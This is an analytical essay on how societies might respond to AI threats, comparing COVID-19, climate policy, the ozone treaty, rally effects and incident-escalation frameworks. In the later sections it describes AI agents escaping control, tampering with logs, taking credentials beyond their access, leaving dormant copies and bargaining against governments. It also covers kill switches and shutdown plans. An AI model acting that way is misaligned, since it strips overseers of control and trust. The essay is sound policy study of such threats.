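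*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, written toward the end of the pandemic, draws a milder conclusion. It predicts a middling response to AI, with plenty of misinformation and political division, and says that people who worry about extinction are probably too worried. A commenter asked what would happen if a middling response to AI also ended in extinction. The commenter has the better argument. The great majority of people survived a middling response to COVID-19 because the virus killed only a small fraction of those it infected, and there is no similar reason to expect a mistake with AI to be survivable.

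### Easier than AI, and harder

In several ways, COVID-19 was an easier threat to recognize than a misaligned AI would be. The virus made people visibly ill. It had no plans, and it couldn't notice that it was being tested and hide. Many businesses opposed lockdowns, but none made money by selling the virus, whereas some of the world's richest companies sell AI and more than a billion people use it. One commenter on Krakovna's post predicted that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to help it block an effective response.

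A country could also do much on its own to protect itself from the virus. New Zealand closed its border and kept deaths very low while other countries were still arguing about what to do. Closing the border wouldn't keep out an AI that another country had built, and no vaccine would protect careful people from a careless developer. AI would therefore resemble the first year of the pandemic, before vaccines were widely available, more than the second, because people's safety would depend on what others did.

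But controlling the virus required far more of ordinary people than slowing the development of the most powerful AIs would. Billions of people had to stay away from work, school and their relatives, and each could weaken the effort by ignoring the rules. Slowing AI development would mainly require a few companies and their chip suppliers to comply, and most people could keep using the AI they already had. A partisan gap like the one in mask-wearing would therefore matter less, though it could still stop the necessary laws from passing.

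This advantage will shrink as people hand more of their work to AI. Today a government could halt the training of new models without closing schools. If it waits until AI runs hospitals, payrolls and power grids, and then has to switch those systems off, the shutdown could disrupt daily life as much as a lockdown.

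## What the response to climate change shows

Climate change does its harm over decades, whereas COVID-19 filled hospitals within weeks. Nobody intends the harm, and no single storm or heat wave shows its full scale. Climate change is therefore the best available test of how people respond to diffuse harm, and the nearest precedent for gradual disempowerment, which would also result from activities that people find useful.

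Governments recognized the danger early. In 1992 they agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, and almost every country joined. Three years later the UN's scientific panel on climate concluded that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence. Yet the world now emits about two thirds more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. People identified the threat and its cause and mostly agreed that it was serious, but in three decades they still haven't acted on the scale they agreed was necessary.

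### Why a warming planet doesn't feel like an attack

The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006), in *If only gay sex caused global warming*, argued that people respond strongly to threats that are intentional, immoral, immediate and abrupt, and that climate change is none of these. Human brains are especially alert to other people and animals, so people pay more attention to an attacker than to melting ice. All societies have moral rules about food and sex, but none, as Gilbert puts it in Random House's *Magic by Numbers*, "has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry". People also react faster to a danger in front of them than to one decades away, and they may not notice a change that is gradual enough.

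Gilbert's four features give different results for the two kinds of AI threat.

| Feature | Climate change | An open attack by an AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody intends the harm | No | Yes, or it looks that way | No |
| It offends people's morals | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes, as when a machine refuses a sick person benefits |
| It is happening now | Partly | Yes | Partly |
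| It happens suddenly | Only in single disasters | Yes | No |

Gilbert made his argument in a newspaper and didn't test it with an experiment, but psychologists have found support for parts of it. In 2013, Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske reported that people judged the same harm to be greater when someone had caused it deliberately. *Climate Change Is Morally Repugnant*, a blog post, objects that many people do worry about the climate, and that a theory about everyone's brain can't explain why others don't. COVID-19 is also a problem for the theory, because governments told half the world to stay home even though the virus had no intentions. The four features probably affect how strongly people react, but a threat doesn't need all of them to provoke a response.

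Elke Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, emphasized how people learn about a risk. People take precautions when they are worried, and recent personal experience is a major source of worry. Most people know climate change through graphs, statistics and forecasts, which rarely produce the gut reaction that a flooded kitchen does. Weber thought worry might be necessary for action but not sufficient, and warned that making people more worried about one risk could make them less worried about others.

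Experience is a poor guide to rare disasters, however. If a river has a 2% chance of flooding each year, about two thirds of people living beside such rivers will see no flood in 20 years (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and many will conclude that they are safe. Dutt and Gonzalez report that people give rare outcomes too little weight when they learn the odds from experience, and too much when they read a description of the odds. They apply this finding to a 1994 study by the economist William Nordhaus, in which climate scientists, who work with models of the future, took unlikely disasters more seriously than economists did.

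The laboratory evidence on rare outcomes is good, but it complicates Weber's argument, because it means a description can alarm people who study it closely and trust it. That fits AI fairly well, since the people who worry most about losing control of AI know the danger only from description.

### What changes people's minds

Floods and heat waves seem to have only a small effect on opinion about climate change, though they should gradually persuade people if experience moves them more than statistics do. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, reviewed 73 papers and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme weather. The papers measured weather and opinion in so many ways that they are hard to compare.

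People also have to connect the weather to the climate for themselves. Howe (2021), in *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion*, suggests that extreme weather may strengthen the views of people who are already worried, while those who are unconcerned attribute it to something else. According to estimates for 2008 to 2018 on the website Skeptical Science, 53% of Democrats in Wyoming but only 14% of Republicans there said they had personally experienced the effects of global warming, although both groups had lived through the same weather.

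Disasters don't seem to change policy much either. On a podcast hosted by Grossmann (2023), *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, the researcher Sam Rowan reported that temperature shocks and natural disasters do not appear to produce climate reforms at any level of government. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that warning shots will persuade people to act on AI. But AI's role in an incident such as AI agents breaking into a company is harder to deny than climate change's role in a storm, which could have happened anyway.

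Political leaders seem to affect public concern about climate change more than the weather does. Gallup figures in The Journalist's Resource show that the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010, although scientists' conclusions had barely changed. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) compared American opinion between 2002 and 2010 with the weather, the supply of scientific information, media coverage, the economy, and the activity of politicians and campaign groups. It found that the actions of politicians and campaign groups were critical, while scientific information had very little effect on national opinion and extreme weather had none. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, campaigned for limits on emissions, but two years later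 most of his party opposed them.

The study covers one country over nine years, including a deep recession that gave people other things to worry about. Some of the influence may also go from voters to politicians, since politicians listen to them. Still, the result fits the response to COVID-19, when party affiliation predicted behavior better than local case counts did.

Some of the doubt that politicians repeated came from people who had set out to create it. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the method to the tobacco industry, which found that it didn't have to prove cigarettes safe as long as the question looked open. A 1969 tobacco industry memo included the line "Doubt is our product." Physicists who had helped that industry, among them Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, later disputed the evidence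 on climate change. Oreskes and Conway think these scientists cared less about money than about stopping government regulation, which they saw as a step toward socialism.

The documents are good evidence that the campaigns existed, but it is harder to say how many minds they changed. Emissions also rose quickly in countries where hardly anyone organized against the science.

It would be easier to create public doubt about the dangers of AI than it was for climate change or tobacco. Oil and tobacco companies had to make a settled question look open, but experts still disagree about whether people will lose control of AI, and well-informed forecasters' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by more than a factor of a hundred. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could simply quote the experts who agree with it. On the other hand, the heads of several AI companies have warned the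 public about their own product, whereas Exxon stressed the uncertainty in public even though its scientists had predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s.

### Paying for everyone else's benefit

Even a government that accepts the science has a reason to leave emissions cuts to others. Imagine ten equal countries. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of $10 billion, and each cut prevents $30 billion of damage, spread evenly over all ten. A country that makes the cut pays $10 billion to avoid $3 billion of damage to itself.

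| | This country cuts | This country doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
| None of the other nine cuts | Loses $7 billion | Gains nothing |
| All of the other nine cut | Gains $20 billion | Gains $27 billion |

Whatever the others do, a country is $7 billion better off if it doesn't cut emissions. If all ten governments reason this way, nobody cuts, and each country misses a gain of $20 billion. Economists call this a *collective action problem*, and it can arise even when everyone is informed and rational.

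Changing the costs or benefits can solve this problem. A country that received more than a third of the total benefit would cut emissions even if it acted alone. If better technology lowered the cost to $2 billion, every country would cut emissions in its own interest. If a country faced a trade penalty of more than $7 billion from the others for refusing, it would lose more by refusing than by cutting.

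Some political scientists doubt that this is the main obstacle. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that governments mostly adopt or reject climate policies without much regard to what other countries do, and that the main conflict is domestic, between industries that would gain and those that would lose. The response to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries set their own climate targets, gives them some support. By November 2026 no other country had followed, as the president of the previous year's climate summit pointed out in Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). But staying in the agreement requires little, because it doesn't penalize countries that miss their targets, and the climate scientist Johan Rockström thinks other countries do make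 less effort when the United States does little.

It matters for AI which explanation is right. If the main obstacle is fear of losing out to other countries, an agreement between the United States and China could remove much of it. If the main obstacle is the influence of companies that would lose money, the agreement might never win political approval in either country.

### Most people would pay, and most don't know it

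*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), by Peter Andre and colleagues, draws on interviews with almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. In the interviews, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but the average guess for how many others in their country would do so was only 43%. People underestimated their compatriots' willingness to contribute in all 125 countries.

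This is the same pluralistic ignorance as in the smoke-filled room, but worldwide, and it can sustain itself. Suppose those 69 people in every hundred would pay only if they expected at least half of the others to. If they all expect only 43 to pay, none of them does, and each takes the result as proof that people don't care. The survey didn't ask whether people's willingness depended on others in this way, but it found that people were more willing to contribute in countries where they thought others were willing too. In a separate experiment in the United States, Andre's team found that telling people how many of their fellow citizens were trying to fight global warming led them to give more to a climate charity.

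However, saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised the price of fuel and flights. Two years later, 59% approved a law that set a net-zero emissions target and relied on subsidies. Hidden willingness to act is probably real, but it is lower than 69% and depends on who pays.

People may also underestimate how many others want action on AI. Most Americans want their government to ensure human control of AI, but a politician who thinks that only a small minority cares has little reason to act. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking people what they want and what they think others want. If the gap is as large as it is for climate change, publishing it might motivate people more than another warning would.

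### The ozone treaty

Countries have dealt successfully with one diffuse threat to the atmosphere. Refrigerators and spray cans once contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which thin the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs, although scientists had not yet settled what was causing the Antarctic losses. Every member of the UN eventually joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

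The damage to the ozone layer was unintended and invisible, so the treaty to stop it is strong evidence that people can unite without an attacker. But the incentives were unusually good. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly from preventing cancer, would be dozens of times the cost even if no other country helped. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay to phase them out.

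It helped that only a few companies made CFCs. DuPont, the largest, produced about a quarter of the world's supply and opposed regulation for years. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. In 1986 it accepted the idea of an international limit, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### Where climate policy stands in 2026

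Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than spray cans, but climate policy has done more than the rise in emissions suggests. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) studied about 1,800 climate laws in 133 countries and estimated that the laws prevented about a year's worth of global carbon dioxide emissions between 1999 and 2016. Since 2015, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than experts expected, and solar power seven times faster, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Governments in Germany, China and elsewhere helped make solar panels cheap by paying for them long before they could compete with coal.

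The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now expects current policies to lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, down from 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. If countries kept their pledges, warming would reach 2.6°C. The agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but UNEP says the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. To return to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% by 2035, but they have pledged only 11% to 15%, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports.

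Fossil emissions are likely to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. This would be the first annual drop since 2020, partly because war in Iran made oil expensive. But Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and peat fires, will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. It also reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand. China accounts for half of the emissions these technologies avoid.

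The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on January 27, 2026. It will also leave the 1992 convention on February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations treaty notice *United States of America* (2026). Congress has repealed most of the country's main climate law. In 2025 the United States produced 70% of the combined increase among countries whose emissions rose, according to UNEP figures in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). Many states have kept their own policies, which, together with cheaper technology, could cut American emissions to as much as 46% below their 2005 level by 2035, according to a study described in Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*.

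The latest UN climate summit, COP31 in Turkey, was the longest ever and ended in November without its main agreement. The European Union, Britain and several countries that are especially vulnerable to climate change rejected a proposed pact because it didn't clearly mention cutting fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a goal of getting 35% of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035, which they could do without persuading the rest.

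### What carries over to AI

Clean energy has held up better than the treaties because people buy a cheap solar panel whether or not they worry about the climate. But solar panels took decades to become cheap, and there won't be time for similar progress if AI becomes dangerous within a few years. Faster harm would be easier to notice because it would have more of Gilbert's features, but it would leave less time to respond.

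AI is more like CFCs than fossil fuels in that only a few companies train the most powerful models and governments know who they are, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels. But a company that makes only AI would be giving up its main business, as an oil company would, while DuPont could give up CFCs, which brought in 2% of its revenue, and sell something else. AI also has no obvious substitute. An AI that did most of what people want without the most dangerous abilities might serve as one, but a government that fears a rival will want those abilities too.

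The collective action problem is also probably worse with AI. In the climate example, a country saves the same $7 billion by refusing to cut emissions, however many others cooperate. A country or company that keeps developing AI while its rivals slow down might gain a decisive lead, so the temptation to cheat could grow as more of them cooperate. Partial cooperation may also achieve less, because one AI developer can still build a system that nobody can control after nine others stop, whereas nine of the ten countries would prevent nine tenths of the climate damage by cutting their emissions.

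A slow loss of human influence would be closer to climate change, because almost everyone would contribute to it and get something in return. But climate scientists could point to a clear measurement, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which they have recorded since 1958 and which is about 427.7 parts per million in 2026. There is no comparable record of how many decisions people still make for themselves.

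## What could bring about unified action

Countries agreed to protect the ozone layer even though no one had set out to damage it, but they had good substitutes for CFCs and time to negotiate. People who hope for a faster response to AI usually count on a crisis that rallies voters behind their leaders, a common enemy, a shocking accident, or a warning sign whose meaning governments have agreed on in advance.

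### Rallying behind a leader

In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller described how certain events make American presidents more popular. According to *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003), Mueller required that an event be international, that it directly involve the United States and particularly the president, and that it be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". According to Tallman, Mueller chose international events because they confront the whole nation rather than one part of it. Mueller left out gradual events, and also domestic disasters, riots and scandals, which seemed "at least as likely to exacerbate internal divisions as to soothe them".

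Under these conditions, gradual disempowerment could never cause a rally, and an American company's AI that broke into other American companies probably wouldn't either. A sudden attack on the country could, even if nobody had declared war. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% on September 10, 2001, to 86% on September 15. Among Democrats, it rose from 28% in August to 84% on September 21. The rally began more than two weeks before NATO confirmed who was behind the attacks, so a rally can start without proof. But people suspected al-Qaida almost immediately, so this example doesn't show that a rally can start without a suspect.

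*Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect* (Moore, 2001) lists the rises of at least 10 points in presidential approval that Gallup had measured since 1941. Four of them followed a threat or an attack.

| Event | Rise in approval | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 12 points | 30 weeks |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 13 points | 31 weeks |
| Seizure of American hostages in Iran, 1979 | 13 points | 16 weeks |
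| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 35 points | More than a year |

Of the 15 rallies on the full list before 2001, eight lasted 16 weeks or less. Sixteen weeks is long enough to pass an already drafted law, but rarely long enough to negotiate a treaty. Gallup also found that support for seven of eight recent presidents had fallen at least five points from its peak by the next poll.

Political scientists disagree about whether opposition leaders can prevent a rally. Richard Brody argued that rallies occur only when opposition leaders keep quiet or cautiously support the president, so that the public hears no criticism. Hetherington and Nelson think that politicians usually keep quiet because they see that the public already supports the president. The day after the hostages were seized in Iran, the Republican candidate John Connally criticized President Carter. The public reacted so badly that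 Connally soon called on everyone to rally behind Carter. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism starts a rally and that the opposition's silence helps it last. Bush's approval among Democrats was down to 45% by October 2002, after Democratic leaders had spent months criticizing him on the economy and other domestic issues.

Brody gave a good counterexample to the idea that patriotism is enough to make people rally behind a leader. Americans rallied behind President Ford in 1975, when Cambodian forces seized the ship *Mayaguez*, but not behind President Johnson in 1968, when North Korea seized the *Pueblo*. Hetherington and Nelson attribute the difference to Ford sending in the Marines while Johnson left the ship in North Korean hands. If they are right, people rally behind a leader who visibly acts. The worry is that after an attack by an unidentified AI, a president would be under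 pressure to act before anyone knew whom to act against.

Rallying behind a leader is also different from agreeing about a threat. In March 2001, 30% of Americans said they trusted the government to do what was right always or most of the time. Two weeks after the September 11 attacks 64% did, but by July 2002 the figure was almost back where it started. A January 2002 poll shows why the trust didn't last. In it, 69% trusted the government when the question mentioned the war on terrorism, but only 38% did when it mentioned the economy, health care and education. After an AI attack, a president would have a few months of unusual freedom on security, and could use it to restrain AI development or speed it up. Americans would rally behind their president and Chinese citizens behind theirs, which could make cooperation between the two countries harder.

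Some rallies in presidential approval happen without an enemy. Moore attributes seven of the 16 rallies on Gallup's list to the hope of peace, including the one that followed the Vietnam peace agreement of 1973. A president who reached an agreement with China on AI might therefore gain support, although Brody found that summits with the Soviet Union were as likely to lower approval as to raise it.

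### A common enemy

President Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. Two weeks later Reagan told high school students in Maryland how much easier the talks would have been if another species had threatened the world: "We'd forget all the little local differences that we have between our countries" (Reagan Foundation's *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School* (1985)). Gorbachev said in a 1987 speech that he wouldn't dispute the idea but that it was early to worry about an invasion from space.

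Reagan returned to the idea in Chicago in 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Nuclear Arms Analogy Loses Chicagoans in the Heavens*, he said that people already faced a common threat of this kind, a weapon that could destroy the world, and asked why they didn't recognize it and come together. One answer is that the weapons, unlike the aliens, belonged to the two countries that were supposed to unite against them. AI also has owners, at least until it escapes. Governments might unite against an AI that had clearly escaped everyone's control, but they would first have to believe that no rival was behind it.

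Even an obvious enemy doesn't unite everyone it threatens. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939 and joined Britain only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The alliance that won the war fell apart within a few years. An AI that could bargain might likewise offer one government a deal at another's expense.

The best-known experiment on bringing hostile groups together used shared problems rather than an enemy. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The staff divided them into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and had them compete for prizes. The groups were soon burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Shared meals and films didn't calm them, so the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*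 describes how the drinking water stopped and the staff blamed "vandals". Later a truck wouldn't start, and the two groups pulled it with a rope. After several such problems, most of the hostility was gone.

At an earlier camp in 1949, Sherif had tried uniting two rival groups of boys against a common enemy by having them play softball together against an outside team. It worked for a while, but he dropped the method because it replaces one conflict with a larger one.

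At Sherif's second camp, in 1953, the boys refused to turn on each other. They had made friends before the staff separated them, and they came to suspect the staff of causing the trouble. Sherif stopped the study and said little about it afterward. Australian Book Review describes how the writer Gina Perry reconstructed this episode from interviews and newly released records. She found that the researchers had also pushed the boys at Robbers Cave into conflict. Her evidence weakens Sherif's claim that competition breeds hatred, but it does less to weaken the claim that shared problems reduce it. Still, the 22 boys at Robbers Cave came from similar families and are a very small sample for predicting how rival governments will behave.

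In the water problem, the boys wrongly blamed vandals for blocking the supply, which the staff had done, but they cooperated anyway because the remedy was the same whoever was responsible. Rival governments could likewise work together on defenses against AI attacks while disagreeing about who had launched the last one. They would need to notice the danger first, though, and it may be easier to overlook than thirst.

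### Do robots make people less prejudiced?

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested a mild version of Reagan's idea in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, which reports six studies with about 3,000 participants. They suspected that thinking about robots would make the differences between people seem smaller. Christians and Muslims, for example, have different beliefs, but unlike robots, both are made of flesh and blood.

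| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | Answered questions about robots and about people of other races, religions, nationalities and sexual orientations | Those more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced (correlations from −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 323 | Read that robots were taking jobs, or that robots were just a fad | Slightly less prejudice in the first group on two of three measures; the third was inconclusive |
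| 599 | Rated members of other groups as in-laws, doctors or leaders, with or without a robot among the candidates | Ratings of people were 7.7 points higher, out of 100, with the robot |
| 729 | Shared out bonuses averaging $100 in an imaginary community | Black workers got $4.67 less than White workers without robots in the community, and $1.29 less with them |
| 583 | Wrote about robots, about a time they were anxious, or about breakfast | Those who wrote about robots identified with one more group of people, but were no less prejudiced overall |
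| 607 | Read that robots might soon marry people and run for office, or read a neutral text | Ratings of people from other groups were 5.2 points higher after the robot text |

The average effect across the studies was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. About 57% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had been thinking about robots would be less prejudiced than a randomly chosen person who hadn't. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted.

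Some of the results may have simpler explanations. People who have just imagined a robot as a military commander might rate almost any human more highly without feeling closer to humanity. The robot text in the last study also asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans, which nearly told them what the researchers hoped to find. The bonus experiment is harder to explain away, although the money was imaginary and the pay gap for Asian workers didn't shrink by a statistically significant amount.

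Outside the laboratory, Jackson and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Across 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also became more openly prejudiced, partly because unemployment rose. The team suggests that people unite when they see robots as a group of outsiders, but compete with each other when they see automation as an economic change, such as the introduction of self-checkout counters.

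Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, also got a contrary result. In one experiment, 400 people saw news pages modeled on those of Jackson and colleagues. A greater sense of threat from robots made people less willing to help members of other groups, but didn't change their willingness to help their own. The experiment isn't an exact replication, because it measured helpfulness instead of prejudice, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that robots make people feel like one group. Another team that included Yu found that exposure to highly capable robots makes people feel less in control of their lives and want clearer social rankings, according to PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort*.

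All of these studies are about robots that work or compete for jobs. None tested how people respond to an AI that attacks them, and an attack might unite people much more. The evidence for a unifying effect is weak for workplace AI, the kind people are most likely to meet in the next few years.

### Accidents and shocks

A single event can also change policy by giving an opening to people who already wanted change. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed this theory in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Before such an event, an industry can often keep its problems off the political agenda. Afterward, its critics can point to a failure everyone has seen, and officials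 can't quietly settle the matter before the public hears of it.

Unified action doesn't require an enemy, but it helps if somebody is ready to push for it after a disaster. Birkland found that earthquakes prompted more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did, because an organized community of scientists and engineers was already pressing for action on earthquakes.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 fits the definition well. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but roughly 140,000 people left the area. Regulators stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, then required better operator training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area. The industry set up its own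 institute to inspect plants, because another accident at any one company could have shut down the plants of every company.

The same type of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977. The operators there caught the problem in time, and an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo urging new instructions for operators, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. So people ignored a near miss and then acted after an accident that killed nobody. The accident was also easy to attribute, since the damaged reactor stood in one place and investigators could question everyone who worked there.

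The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, hurt nobody either, but the response sped up a dangerous technology. Americans realized that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to their cities. President Eisenhower knew from secret spy flights that the Soviet lead was smaller than the public feared, and tried to calm people. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the military research agency ARPA, and Congress had voted about $1 billion for education in science and other subjects. The country also built missiles faster. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", but by the end of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Mueller counted Sputnik as an event that could cause a rally, though it doesn't appear on Gallup's list of large rallies.

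The two cases seem to differ mainly in whose technology was involved. Americans made their own reactors safer after one failed at Three Mile Island, but they responded to Sputnik, a rival's success, by building more of their own technology. An American AI that escaped from an American company would be more like Three Mile Island, and a Chinese AI that suddenly outperformed every American one would be more like Sputnik. A single incident could resemble both. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the incident showed that the company couldn't contain them and that they were very good at hacking, an ability a rival government might want for itself.

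### Deciding in advance what counts

In an undeclared conflict, a threshold agreed in advance could partly replace a declaration by helping officials recognize when ordinary policy is no longer enough. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which officials had no such threshold. RAND's European branch ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. In the second half, anyone could download a rival model that was just as capable and had few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

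The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem instead of responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. They wanted to cooperate with other countries, but found negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun.

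Nothing in the exercise was out of human control, and the officials knew that criminals were responsible. They would probably have found it even harder to agree on what they were facing if, like the players in RAND's American exercise, they hadn't known who was attacking.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a warning scale as one attempt at a threshold. Level 1 means researchers have seen signs of lost control only in laboratories or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in products, or several research findings that point the same way. Level 3 means a consistent pattern across different products or uses. Level 4 means widespread incidents, measurable harm, deliberate concealment by an AI, or at least three kinds of warning sign in a single case.

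The Hugging Face intrusion shows how people could still argue about which level applies. It began in a controlled test of an unreleased model, which suggests level 1. But the agents also tampered with logs, took credentials they weren't supposed to have and broke into a real company, which sounds more like level 4. A committee would have to settle such questions before an incident, or it would repeat the debate in the European exercises, this time over levels.

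*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a plan that links the severity of an incident to a response. The plan distinguishes an AI that is deliberately working against people from an accident in which AI systems interact in ways nobody can oversee.

| Severity | Response to an AI working against people | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the AI, using other AIs against it | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
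| Class 1 | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries |

Gruetzemacher recommends handling accidents with circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The 7% breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, without anyone having to decide whether investors were panicking. But people need to authorize each step taken against a hostile AI, because it may adapt or leave dormant copies of itself that restart when the emergency ends. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if the country had backup food, medicine and power supplies.

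The plan leaves detection and verification to others, but nobody can choose the correct column without knowing whether an AI is working against people. That choice would have been hard for the Hugging Face intrusion, which fits partly in each column. Automatic breakers in the class 0 row would be useful whichever column applies, which is a good reason to build them first.

How a threshold defines harm also affects which incidents trigger a response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten incidents. The rules worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state's cyber-espionage campaign. They missed harm that builds up from many small cases unless somebody first grouped the cases. The rules also excluded a military targeting system, because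 existing regulations exclude military AI.

Existing laws have larger gaps. California's SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It generally covers the theft of a powerful model's weights only if someone is hurt or property is damaged. Countries, by contrast, must report even a single case of smallpox to WHO. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar list of reportable events for AI, which would include an AI escaping its developer's control.

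Diffuse harm is a problem for any threshold of this kind. OpenAI estimates that in any week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm triggered by that level of harm would never stop, and people would learn to ignore it, but without an alarm nobody would look into a serious harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harm as banks treat fraud, accepting a normal level and raising an alarm when losses rise abnormally. That would catch a sudden rise, but a slow one could still become the new normal, as in the imaginary ministry, unless current levels are compared with those of a fixed starting year.

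### Four possible triggers compared

The table gives ratings for four events that might unite people against an AI threat. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence so far, and each is for the most likely version of the event.

| Trigger | Visible? | Attributable? | Unifying? | Timely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI caught escaping | Medium: few people notice unless somebody discloses it | High if the developer shares its records, otherwise low | Low: most people lose nothing they can see | High: the AI is still weak enough to catch |
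| An attack that kills many people | High: it would lead the news everywhere | Low at first: a state or terrorists are more familiar suspects | High within a country, low between rivals | Low: the AI may already be hard to stop |
| Mass job loss | High, but it may take years to look like one event | Medium: trade, immigration and recessions are rival explanations | Low: some people lose jobs while others profit | Medium: people still have influence, but less than before |
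| Agreement among AI developers on a danger | Medium: it makes news, but many people suspect a motive | High: the developers are describing their own products | Medium: it could bind competitors, but rival governments may see a trick | High: it can come before any harm |

Nothing unites people more than large numbers of deaths, and the events that would cause them tend to come latest. An attack would come earlier if a person used a fairly weak AI to carry it out, but then the public would mainly blame that person.

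The rating for how unifying an escape would be is the most open to doubt. The July intrusion changed few people's minds, but it happened when governments had no plans for such a case. If the United States and China had agreed beforehand that an escape of that kind would trigger a joint investigation, they would have had to act or openly break their word. An advance agreement could therefore get governments to respond to an event that would otherwise alarm only specialists.

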